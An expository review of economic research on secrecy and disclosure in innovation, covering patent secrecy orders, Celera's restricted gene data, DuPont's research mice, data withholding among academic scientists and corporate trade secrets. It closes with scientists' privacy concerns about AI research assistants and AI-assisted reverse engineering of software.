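The wartime data provide little evidence about what happened while an order was in force. To study this in peacetime, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2020), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders the government later lifted. Outsiders could not see or cite these patents while they were secret, so the study examines the older public patents on which the secret inventions built.

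Suppose an inventor patents an underwater microphone in 1980. In 1985 someone files an improvement, which the government keeps secret until 1990, while the original patent stays public. If the improvement had also been public, some inventors would have built on it and cited the original patent as well. The original patent should therefore collect fewer citations between 1985 and 1990 than a similar patent whose improvement was published normally.

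De Rassenfosse and colleagues found these similar patents in two steps. They first matched each secret patent to open patents from the same technical class and filing year, using only open patents handled by examiners who had also handled secret applications. They then matched the older patents cited by the secret group to those cited by the open group, based on class, filing year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and the number of citations received before the secrecy order. The main analysis covers only orders that lasted more than three years, because patents at that time typically took about two years to become public and a short order might not have delayed disclosure.

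While the orders were in force, the older patents linked to secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations than their matches, a reduction that de Rassenfosse and colleagues put at 41%. Their estimates range from 30% to 50%, and measuring the similarity of patent texts gave comparable results. Before adjustment, the linked patents received 1.56 citations and their matches 2.35, a gap of about a third. The reduction was greatest among inventors who worked far away and in the same field. Distant inventors are the least likely to hear about an invention informally, so they may depend more on published information.

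The reduction persisted after the secret patents were published, and was 45% when the count continued for five years after publication. The percentages are from the 2020 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri's *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), gives no percentage but reports a large negative effect that outlasts the orders. The team became more cautious about its broader conclusion. The 2020 abstract described the results as evidence that patents enable disclosure, while the December 2023 version described them as evidence suggesting that patents "may facilitate" disclosure. De Rassenfosse also stressed in EPFL's *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024) that the results cover a particular set of patents. After matching and the three-year limit, the main estimate depends on only 297 secret patents,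 all with orders that the government was eventually willing to lift.

Sensitive inventions also tend to cluster. If the Navy wanted one sonar improvement kept secret, it may have wanted the next three kept secret too, and those would be missing from the citation counts. Some of the 41% may therefore reflect inventions that were made but kept secret. Counting citations for five more years helps only if the related orders had ended by then.

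The study also compares secrecy with patenting, not with free publication. A patent discloses how an invention works but lets its owner stop others from using it. Outsiders might have built even more on these inventions if they had been published without patents, so secrecy could do more harm relative to full openness than it does relative to patenting.

Bottai, de Rassenfosse and Raiteri (2025) used a new method to measure which inventions from a federal research program for small businesses reached the market. A similar analysis of secrecy orders could test whether the Du Pont result holds across many more firms.

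### Who could still use the secrets

De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that the loss of follow-on invention did not extend to US government agencies, which continued to develop the lines of research that the secret patents had opened. The government could still build on these inventions because it had access to them, but it lost what outsiders might have added.

OSRD's contractors were in a similar position during the war. Archival letters that Gross cites show they could ask to disclose secret inventions, particularly to military suppliers. One 1942 memo describes how an applicant could petition to tell "reliable and responsible persons" about an invention when development or manufacturing required it. This may explain why long secrecy did not reduce citations to contractors' patents, since a limited group of engineers and suppliers might have been enough to keep follow-on work going.

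But contractors also had a paying customer and funding for related research, which affected postwar industry in ways that went well beyond secrecy. These advantages could have kept a line of research going even if no one had permission to share it. To separate their effects from the benefits of sharing, researchers would need records of which contractors got permission, whom they told, and whether their inventions led to more follow-on work than those of contractors who told no one.

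## Restricted access to genes, research mice and other materials

A secrecy order can hide even the existence of an invention. More often, an owner lets outsiders know about a result but controls who may use it and for what. For example, a company may sell access to a database or supply a mouse strain only to laboratories that sign a license. Such partial secrecy is easier to study than full secrecy because researchers can see which results the owner restricted and when the restriction ended.

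Partial and full secrecy affect follow-on research in different ways. People who know about a restricted result can ask for a license, wait for the restriction to end or work on something else. People who have never heard of the result can't respond in any of these ways, so full secrecy may well do more harm to follow-on innovation. But they might also make the same discovery themselves and use it freely, whereas using a result they know someone owns could bring legal trouble. Evidence about restricted genes and mice therefore shows how much the terms of access matter, but not whether full secrecy does more or less harm than restricted access.

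### Celera's gene sequences

In the late 1990s two projects were competing to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical units in human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project had started in 1990 and posted its sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a company led by Craig Venter, began sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it published an incomplete draft. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera controlled the sequence of each gene by contract until the public project had sequenced that gene too.

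Anyone could view Celera's data for free if they agreed not to commercialize it or pass it on, and academics could publish research based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for fuller access, while universities and other nonprofits paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a license. The buyers knew all the data would be free within about two years, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

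Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6% of known human genes. The simplest comparison is with the 2,851 genes that entered the public database that year.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average publications, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Any reported link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
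| Well-established link to a trait or disease | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists published about each gene each year from 1970 to 2000. The adjustment cut the gap in publications by more than half and the gap in diagnostic tests by more than a third. Williams puts the remaining reduction at roughly 20–30%, although the adjusted estimates for individual outcomes range from about 12% to 35% of the average for all genes.

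Following the same gene over time also deals with selection, since a gene's medical promise does not change when its legal status does. While a gene was available only from Celera, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a difference equal to 45% of the average for all genes. Publications rose in the first year that the gene was public and then stayed at the higher level. If scientists had merely been holding back finished papers until the restriction ended, publications should have risen briefly and then fallen.

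### Why a short restriction had lasting effects

The most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, so the later group spent an extra year under Celera's terms. Earlier publications on a gene did not predict when it was re-sequenced, which suggests that the timing had little to do with the gene's importance.

Scientists were soon publishing about equally often on the two groups, but the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a reported link to a trait or disease through 2009, when the data end. Equal yearly publication rates didn't close this gap because known links accumulate over time. Suppose scientists find links for three more genes in every hundred each year. If they start on one group a year late, it will stay three genes per hundred behind even after they begin studying both groups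 equally. Scientists would have had to give the late group extra attention to close the gap, and they had no particular reason to do so.

The data are consistent with one year of restriction causing a permanent loss of exactly one year of research, but they do not prove it, because the gap between the groups was significant at the usual 5% level only in 2007 and 2008. Wartime secrecy orders left a similar gap. Inventors eventually took up the released ideas but did not make up for the lost years.

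These figures may overstate the harm Celera's restrictions did to society. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. Celera's entry may also have made the whole genome available earlier. The public project originally planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If Celera would not have entered without the prospect of selling data, letting it restrict access to 6% of genes may have made the others available sooner. Williams takes Celera's entry as given and examines only the effects of the restrictions afterwards.

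The restrictions affected academics even though they could use the data for free. Some were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others hoped their research would lead to a product, which would have required a license.

Companies that wanted to use Celera's data to develop a diagnostic test had a bargaining problem. If a company developed the test before negotiating, it would already have spent its research money, and Celera could demand a large share of the profits. If it negotiated first, it had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and might copy it. Arrow described a similar problem for sellers, who have to reveal an idea to sell it, but here the buyer of the data had the idea to protect.

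### Patents on genes

Celera also applied for patents on its genes, but the patent office rejected most of the applications. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes in general had almost no effect on follow-on research, even though patents, like Celera's contracts, require outsiders to get a license for commercial work.

Companies tend to patent promising genes, which biases a simple comparison in favor of patents. In such a comparison, 13.6% of patented genes appeared in diagnostic tests, compared with 6.2% of the rest. To avoid this bias, Sampat and Williams looked only at genes that someone had tried to patent in applications filed from late 2000 to 2005. Of these 15,524 genes, 4,858 received a patent and 10,666 did not. Scientists and drug companies had given the two groups about equal attention before the applications,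 and the groups did not diverge afterwards. The estimates rule out a change of more than about 2% in publications or clinical trials. They are less precise for diagnostic tests, ruling out only a reduction of more than 17%.

A second method used differences among patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents much more readily than others, and which examiner gets an application seems to be close to random within a specialist unit in a given year. An application that reaches a lenient examiner is therefore more likely to succeed for reasons unrelated to the gene. The results were similar but less precise. They ruled out reductions of more than 9% in publications and clinical trials, but not a 40% reduction in diagnostic tests.

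Sampat and Williams suggest that disclosure explains why Celera's contracts reduced research when patents did not. Every DNA sequence in the patent applications they studied went into open databases such as GenBank, whether or not the patent office granted the patent. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its sequences out of those databases. Scientists who searched GenBank for genes to study would not have found them, and fewer scientists studying a gene would mean fewer discoveries for companies to develop.

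This explanation is plausible, but the contrast between the two studies does not establish it. The patent study compares genes that were all openly available, so it measures the effect of exclusive rights, not of disclosure. The Celera study cannot separate these two effects, because when the public project re-sequenced a gene, the sequence entered the open databases and the need for a license disappeared at the same time. Celera had also let people look at its data but not freely copy the sequences or combine them with others, which is a narrower restriction than keeping the sequences secret.

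The contracts may also have intimidated academics more than patents did. Academics often ignore patents, but they had to accept Celera's terms before they could see any of its data. Gene patents may also have been narrower than many people feared. In 1998 the patent office's head of biotechnology said that a gene patent covered every use of the gene, but some patent lawyers disagreed, and courts heard too few cases to settle the question.

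The comparison group may also be flawed. Nearly 8,000 human genes had patents, but only 4,858 got one from the applications in the study. Some of the genes counted as unpatented may have had older patents, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the harm. A better test of disclosure would compare genes in the open databases with genes outside them, all under identical license terms.

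### DuPont's engineered mice

Research mice help test the disclosure explanation, because scientists had already published descriptions of the strains that DuPont restricted. In the 1980s biologists developed several ways to alter mouse genes so they could study human diseases. Knock-out methods delete a gene, Onco methods insert one that makes the mouse prone to cancer, and Cre-lox methods switch a gene off in a chosen tissue.

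Patents covered all three methods, but their owners treated them differently. The University of Utah never enforced its knock-out patent, and the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit mouse repository in Maine, supplied knock-out mice at about cost. DuPont controlled the Onco and Cre-lox patents. Its license required scientists to report progress every year, limited their freedom to share mice with colleagues and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any later product. Very few institutions signed. Some scientists got mice informally from colleagues, who often wanted to be coauthors in return. Making a strain from scratch took at least 18 months.

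In 1998 DuPont reached an agreement with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics access to Cre-lox mice. A similar agreement covered Onco mice in 1999. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Murray, Aghion and colleagues used these agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a mouse strain publish a paper describing it, and later users normally cite that paper. The team tracked citations to 2,171 such papers: 28 on Cre-lox mice, 102 on Onco mice, and the rest on knock-out mice or natural mutants, whose availability did not change. A difference-in-differences analysis compared changes in citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers with changes in citations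 to the rest. The percentages here come from the study's 2009 version.

Once new work had had two years to reach print, citations to the newly accessible mice were about 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase grew from 22% in the next three years to 43% after that, so the agreements did more than release a backlog of delayed projects. Citations from leading journals rose by 41%.

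Much of the new research came from people who had not worked with a particular mouse before, and it covered new subjects. The table shows the change in citations from senior authors, institutions and journals that had cited the original paper in earlier years, and from those that had not. It also shows the change in the number of subject keywords on the citing papers.

| Source or subject of the citation | New to that mouse | Seen before with that mouse |
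|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13%* |
| Institutions | +27% | +13%* |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −8%* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

Research on a mouse strain usually becomes more repetitive as the strain ages. According to the American Economic Association, later citations of papers from 1992–94 introduced fewer new keywords each year. After the agreements, the number of new keywords rose again for Cre-lox and Onco mice but kept falling for knock-out mice. A laboratory that already has a mouse and a successful project can continue under restrictive terms. The terms matter more to a laboratory in another field that wants to try an idea with a high chance of failure.

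The direction of these results is more certain than their size, because the change affected only 130 papers. In the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports a version of the analysis that allows the opened mice to follow a different long-term trend from the others. In this version, the immediate increase in citations is smaller, at about 15%, and only marginally significant, although citations then grow about 5% a year faster than before. There was no sign that citations for the opened mice were already rising relative to the others before the agreements. But some laboratories may have switched from knock-out mice to the newly opened ones, which would exaggerate the overall increase in research.

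Restrictions are supposed to encourage people to create new materials, so openness might have reduced the supply of new mice. Murray and colleagues found no such reduction among the scientists who used DuPont's methods to create new strains. Their finding is weaker evidence about whether a company would invest in inventing a technology like Cre-lox if it expected to have to give academics free use of it.

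### Legal terms and physical access

The two agreements removed different obstacles. Onco mice had been available from the Jackson Laboratory since the early 1990s, in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal risk of using them. Citations from applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get before 1998. After the agreement, citations from basic journals more than doubled, with no change in applied ones. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 28 Cre-lox papers, but the pattern is plausible, since basic researchers needed the mouse itself, while applied researchers also had to worry about DuPont's claim on their products.

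Lost disclosure cannot explain all of the harm to research, because scientists could read about the Onco mice and obtain them, yet DuPont's terms still seem to have discouraged applied research. Gene patents may have been less harmful partly because their owners enforced them less. Sampat and Williams note that there was little litigation over gene patents, whereas DuPont made demands that universities found unacceptable.

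Patents can also discourage research on published findings. A scientist may publish a discovery and apply for a patent on it at the same time, but the patent office often takes years to decide. In the meantime, others can read the paper without knowing whether they will need a license. Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?*, used this delay to test the effect of the patent itself. They compared citations to papers before and after the office granted the matching patent, with unpatented papers from the same journals as a control group.

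The 2005 version of the study covers 169 pairs of patents and papers. Murray and Stern found that after a patent was granted, citations to the paired paper fell 9–17% below the expected rate. The decline grew over time and was particularly clear for papers by researchers at public institutions. The papers remained in print, so loss of access to the published findings cannot explain the decline.

This result is hard to reconcile with the near-zero effect of gene patents. The gene study has the better comparison group, because it compares only genes that someone had tried to patent. Interest in papers about patented discoveries may fade faster for other reasons, which would look like harm from the patent. But the studies also cover different inventions and periods, so patents could have discouraged research in one case and not the other.

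Making a material easy to obtain can help research even when no one is enforcing a patent. Scientists sometimes refuse one another's requests for materials, and a strain or cell culture may be lost when its creator retires. Biological resource centers store such materials and supply them to researchers. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied these centers in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011). Their effect is hard to measure because a center may attract materials that would have been popular anyway. The mouse study built on Furman and Stern's approach to this problem. In its 2009 version, Murray and colleagues cite an early draft of Furman and Stern's work as finding that the centers had a significant positive effect on research.

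### What the owners gained and lost

Restricting access to its genes may have cost Celera licensing income too. Its own scientists could not have thought of every use for the genes, and Celera could not license discoveries that outsiders never made. Sampat and Williams argue that the evidence, taken at face value, implies that the contracts left both Celera and society worse off than patents would have. That seems likely for licensing income, but Celera was also selling subscriptions. Drug companies paid millions of dollars a year because they could not get the data elsewhere, and they would have had little reason to pay if a patent application had put the data in GenBank. Neither study compares the subscription income with the licensing income that Celera may have lost.

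DuPont appears to have given up less by giving academics easier access to its mice. Aghion et al. (2010), in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, found that public-sector research using Cre-lox mice rose by 47% after the agreement, while patenting by companies did not appear to change. The agreements were meant for academics, so DuPont could still try to sell licenses to companies. It lost its claim on products that academic laboratories might develop, but that claim had probably been worth little because so few institutions had signed its license.

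## Withholding and delay among academic scientists

Celera and DuPont restricted access to genes and mice to make money. Many university scientists also hold back their work, though they seem to have less reason to, since the priority rule gives them credit only for what they publish. Researchers have surveyed them since the 1990s about how often they do it and why.

### How often scientists hold back

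Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) sent a questionnaire to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health, and 2,167 replied. Eric Campbell and colleagues then looked more closely at genetics, hearing from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 best-funded universities, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Vogeli, Yucel and colleagues (2006), in *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, asked 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows similar questions. Walsh, Cohen and Cho (2007), in *Where excludability matters*, asked 507 academic biomedical researchers whether they could get what they needed from others.

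| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and colleagues | Delayed a publication by more than six months, at least once in three years | 19.8% |
| Blumenthal and colleagues | Refused to share results with another university scientist in three years | 8.9% |
| Campbell and colleagues | Had a request about published work refused, at least once in three years (geneticists who had asked) | 47% |
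| Campbell and colleagues | Refused such a request in three years (geneticists) | 12% |
| Vogeli and colleagues | Had a request about published work refused (trainees) | 23.0% |
| Vogeli and colleagues | Had a request about unpublished work refused (trainees) | 20.6% |
| Vogeli and colleagues | Refused a request about their own published work (trainees) | 7.9% |
| Walsh and colleagues | Did not get the last research material they asked for | about 19% |

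The 47% figure is the share of people who met at least one refusal. Campbell's geneticists reported that other scientists refused only about 10% of their requests. The two figures are consistent, because someone who makes six requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has a 47% chance of being refused at least once. Blumenthal's team concluded from their own lower figures that withholding was not widespread.

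Withholding may have become more common. *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) put the refusal rate among genomics researchers at 18% for 2003–04, compared with Campbell's 10% for the late 1990s. The surveys used different samples and somewhat different questions, so part of the increase may not be real.

Jerry Thursby and colleagues surveyed more than 7,000 researchers in nine disciplines for a 2018 paper. According to Physics World's *most researchers disclose their results before publication*, over two-thirds had disclosed the results of at least one study before its formal publication. The share was around 75% among mathematicians, social scientists and biologists, and 67% among physical scientists. Like Blumenthal's survey, Thursby's needed only one instance to classify a researcher, so a biologist who presented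 one study early and held back another for a year would count as open in Thursby's survey and as a delayer in Blumenthal's.

The 2018 survey also found that some scientists left crucial results out of their public talks. But those who disclosed early often did so to get feedback, credit or collaborators. Some hoped to deter others from working on exactly the same problem, so even a scientist worried about competition may have a reason to disclose early.

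### Effort, competition and commerce

Geneticists who admitted withholding data about published work most often said that producing the material or information took too much effort (80%). Other reasons included protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish (64%) and protecting their own (53%). Respondents could give several reasons. Too much effort is easier to admit than fear of a rival, but it is probably more than an excuse. Walsh and colleagues examined which requests failed, rather than scientists' stated reasons for refusing, and also found that the burden of providing materials mattered.

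Refusing a request because of the cost is hardly secrecy in the usual sense, since the holder may not care who learns the result. It has the same effect on the person who asked, but it needs a different remedy. Repositories like the one that supplied research mice can take over storing and shipping materials, but they do little about rivalry.

In interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, researchers who worked with human subjects or animals worried more about being "scooped", or beaten to publication, than plant scientists did, because their fields were more crowded. One systems biologist thought the fear was mostly misplaced in basic science, where only "a handful of people" could follow the work.

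Sharing work early seems to harm scientists less often than they fear. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. About 2% of respondents said they had lost a claim to priority, or publication in the journal they wanted, because they had posted a paper. That is reassuring for people who already post their papers, but scientists in the most competitive fields may have avoided preprints because they expected such losses.

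In Blumenthal's survey, scientists commercializing their research had 3.15 times the odds of delaying publication, after adjustment for other differences, and 2.45 times the odds of refusing to share. If 10% of scientists without commercial activity delayed a paper, an odds ratio of 3.15 would imply that about 26% of those with it did. Having a research relationship with a company was much more weakly associated with delay, with an odds ratio of 1.34, which would raise the same 10% to about 13%.

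Scientists who published more were slightly more likely to refuse requests. They also get more requests, which gives them more chances to refuse one, so this correlation is not evidence that withholding makes people productive.

Patents explain little of the problem. Walsh's team found that they hardly affected access to knowledge. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, conclude that academics exclude one another mainly through secrecy and by not sharing materials. This makes sense because a biologist who ignores a patent still needs the cell line to run the experiment.

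### How much is due to industry money

Scientists with industry funding may be more secretive because of the sponsor, or because companies prefer to fund topics that were worth keeping secret anyway. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2011), in *Delay and Secrecy*, tried to separate the two explanations using data on German academics, adjusting for which researchers get outside sponsors. They found that a 10% increase in industry's share of a researcher's sponsorship raises the probability of delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points. The 2015 journal version also concludes that industry sponsorship jeopardizes disclosure.

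That is a large effect for a researcher who depends on companies. It still leaves much withholding unexplained, since many of the reasons the geneticists gave, such as the effort involved or a student who needs a paper, could arise in a laboratory that has never had a corporate sponsor. The adjustment is also only as good as the information on why researchers sought sponsors.

Sponsors sometimes try to block publication to suppress unfavorable results rather than to protect a patent. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* recounts how Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop the University of California at San Francisco from publishing a study that found generic versions of its thyroid drug Synthroid worked just as well. In Blumenthal's survey, 28% of the scientists who had delayed publication said one reason was to slow the spread of "undesired results". They made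 up between 5% and 6% of all respondents and included scientists who censored themselves as well as those under pressure from a sponsor.

Most US and Canadian research universities now limit how long a sponsor can delay a paper, usually to less than six months, and allow delays only so that the sponsor can file patents or remove its own confidential information. Blumenthal's survey counted only delays of more than six months, so repeating it today would miss most of the delays these policies allow.

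Clinical researchers surveyed in *Predictors of clinical trial data sharing* gave mostly the same reasons for withholding data whether they had government or industry funding. The exception was protecting patients, a reason for 42% of those with government funding but only 24% of those with industry funding. Overall, 74% of the researchers, all of whom had published trials, said they had withheld data, or might, to ensure that others used it appropriately. Some feared that a second team would misread it.

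### What refusals cost

Of the geneticists in Campbell's survey, 28% said refusals had left them unable to confirm published research. About a quarter said refusals had significantly delayed one of their own publications, and about a fifth said they had abandoned a promising line of work as a result. In the survey by Vogeli and colleagues, roughly half of the trainees said withholding had hurt the progress of their research. Nearly as many said it had harmed their relationships with other scientists, and a third said it had harmed their education.

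These answers are good evidence that refusals were a nuisance, but a poor measure of how much research they prevented. Nobody checked whether the abandoned projects would have worked, and a scientist who dropped one may have moved on to something equally good. People also tend to remember a refusal better than the nine requests that went through. The studies of engineered mice are more convincing because they tracked what scientists published once access became easier.

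Scientists tend to underreport their own withholding. In Campbell's survey, 47% of those who made requests had been refused at least once, but only 12% admitted refusing a request. Some of this gap arises because a few laboratories with popular materials can refuse many people. But a scientist who replies "after the next paper" may not count that as a refusal, while the person who asked probably does. Researchers who are embarrassed about withholding may also be less likely to return the questionnaire, and about 36% of the scientists in Blumenthal's sample did not respond. The share of faculty who withhold is therefore probably higher than the 9–12% who admit it.

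None of these surveys tracked whether scientists who withheld gained from it overall. Withholding saved them some work and may have helped them keep a lead. But they also gave up the feedback and collaborators that Thursby's respondents sought, and they were presumably party to some of the damaged relationships that the trainees described.

### Unpublished work and AI companies

More recent research looks at what scientists share with AI systems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When these scientists developed a research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the study covers only people who had signed up. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*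 (November 2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, lists privacy among five things they need before they trust an AI agent. Neither study measures how often scientists withhold results from one another, so neither updates the older percentages.

A 2026 dispute shows why privacy worries academic scientists. On September 23, Anthropic announced that agents running its AI model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. It involves enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and sit near repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system used in gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the system for four years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that the team had not yet published its findings but had regularly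 used Claude in its research and shared important results with it. Mestre wanted to know whether the model had made the discovery through its own reasoning or had drawn partly on the team's work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team cannot see those conversations. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (Zhang 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the company also said Claude had made its own contribution by recognizing that the enzymes belonged to a larger system. Mestre had no proof that the company had used the team's material.

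The worry changed how some scientists work, even without proof that it was justified. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre said he would stop using Claude. Sandra Laurentino, a reproductive biologist in Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors and first replaces the variable names with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, who studies hearing and cognition in Auckland, has banned students from uploading protected information to commercial models. Withholding what an experiment is about can make a model's advice on it less useful.

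Withholding and delay may also fail to stop rivals from publishing first. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) points out that a promise not to train on conversations does not necessarily rule out analyzing them in bulk. In a small field, a few people asking about the same odd problem could stand out. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Resolution, argues, however, that AI agents will often reach the same ideas first anyway, using only public information. If Irving is right, keeping ideas away from a chatbot gives little protection, and a scientist who delays publication runs a growing risk of losing priority. Posting a preprint would at least have given the Copenhagen team a public date for its claim, though it would also have shown its rivals where to look.

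## How firms use trade secrets and what changes in the law did

Scientists who hold back a result usually publish it eventually, because otherwise they get no credit for it, but a company can profit from a result while keeping it secret for decades. Economists have studied corporate secrecy by asking research managers how they protect inventions, and by looking at what companies did after changes in the law made secrets easier or harder to keep.

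### What companies say protects their inventions

For the Yale survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research executives at US manufacturers how well different methods protected new inventions in their industries. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

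| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (being first) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning curve (cutting costs through experience) | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Executives rated secrecy as more effective than patents for protecting processes, but not for protecting products. A company can keep a new process out of sight, but it has to show a new product to customers, and rivals can buy it too. Patents were rated highest in the chemical industries, where it is fairly easy to show that a rival is selling the same molecule. Among the 18 industries with the most responses, the drug industry was the only one in which most executives rated product patents above every other method of protection.

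Secrecy ranked higher in a second survey, conducted in 1994. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) report responses from 1,478 manufacturing laboratories on the percentage of their inventions that each method had effectively protected. For products, secrecy and lead time were about equal, at just over 50% each, and patents ranked last among the main methods. For processes, secrecy was clearly first.

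Cohen and his coauthors matched 33 industries across the two surveys, using only large firms. In the Yale survey, secrecy was not among the top two methods for protecting products in any of them. By 1994 it was in the top two in 24. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31. The surveys used different scales, so the size of the change is uncertain, but secrecy also ranked just behind lead time and well ahead of patents in a 1995 government pilot survey with a scale like Yale's. Cohen and his coauthors could not explain the rise. Companies had become more worried about what patents disclose. One chemical executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" Disclosure was the main reason 24% of respondents gave for not patenting a recent invention.

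The Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys covered only manufacturers. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used US Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015. These covered the whole economy outside farming, with extra weight on companies that do R&D. This table shows the share of surveyed companies that called each form of protection very or somewhat important.

| Sector | Trade secrets | Patents on inventions |
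|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 76% | 70% |
| Information technology | 67% | 44% |
| Other manufacturing | 58% | 36% |
| Retail | 45% | 30% |
| Everything else | 25% | 11% |

Most American companies invent little and have little to protect. When Mezzanotti and Simcoe adjusted the figures to represent the average company, only 14% considered trade secrets important and 5% patents. In 2018 the shares were about 19% and 9%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*, while 23% considered nondisclosure agreements, which mostly serve to keep secrets, important. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) reports that companies, including those that do R&D, still rate trade secrets above patents. The Census surveys have no question about lead time, so they cannot show whether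 companies now rate secrecy above it.

Companies often use secrecy and patents together. They may keep a product secret until its launch and then patent it, or patent some parts of a chemical invention and hide the rest. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that companies that value one form of protection tend to value the others too. This matters when assessing the harm secrecy does, because a company that patents its product and hides its manufacturing process still gets some of the benefits of disclosure.

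The ratings also cover only how well secrecy keeps inventions from rivals, and not what a company loses when outsiders cannot improve on them.

### How long a secret lasts

Respondents to the Yale survey also estimated how long rivals would need to copy an invention. The table counts industries by their typical answer for unpatented inventions, many of which companies would have tried to keep secret.

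| Time needed to copy | Typical process | Typical product | Major process | Major product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 8 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 66 | 67 | 20 | 22 |
| 1 to 3 years | 47 | 39 | 84 | 89 |
| More than 3 years, or not possible in time | 8 | 5 | 23 | 15 |

In the early 1980s, an unpatented invention usually gave a company a lead of less than a year if it was ordinary and one to three years if it was major. The lead differed less between processes and products than the ratings for secrecy would suggest. One reason may be that rivals did not depend on leaks. Executives rated independent research by a rival as the best way to learn about a new technology, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products, and secrecy cannot prevent such research. They rated conversations with the inventing company's employees at only 3.6.

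Copying was also expensive. In 76 of 127 industries, copying a typical unpatented process cost more than half of what the inventor had spent on R&D. Some of that spending produced nothing new for society, though one executive told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a company's own research in other areas.

Reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to see how it works, scored 4.8 for learning about products and 4.1 for processes. How easily an invention can be reverse engineered largely determines whether it is worth keeping secret. A buyer can see how a new hinge works by examining it, but analyzing the metal in a steel beam may not reveal how the mill made it so cheaply.

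Software used to be fairly safe even though customers had a copy of it, because companies sold the finished program and kept the source code, the version programmers write and can read. Recovering readable code from a commercial video game took teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), and AI-written imitations of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared and mostly worked. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check their version against the original. Software that runs only on its owner's servers is less exposed because rivals have no copy to work from.

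The law firm DLA Piper predicts that AI will let competitors work out one another's inventions in little more time than it takes to draft a patent application. This is a forecast, and the evidence from games may not carry over to inventions that are harder to check. If the forecast is right, secrecy will lose value relative to patents, because a patent stops a rival from using an invention even if the rival worked it out independently.

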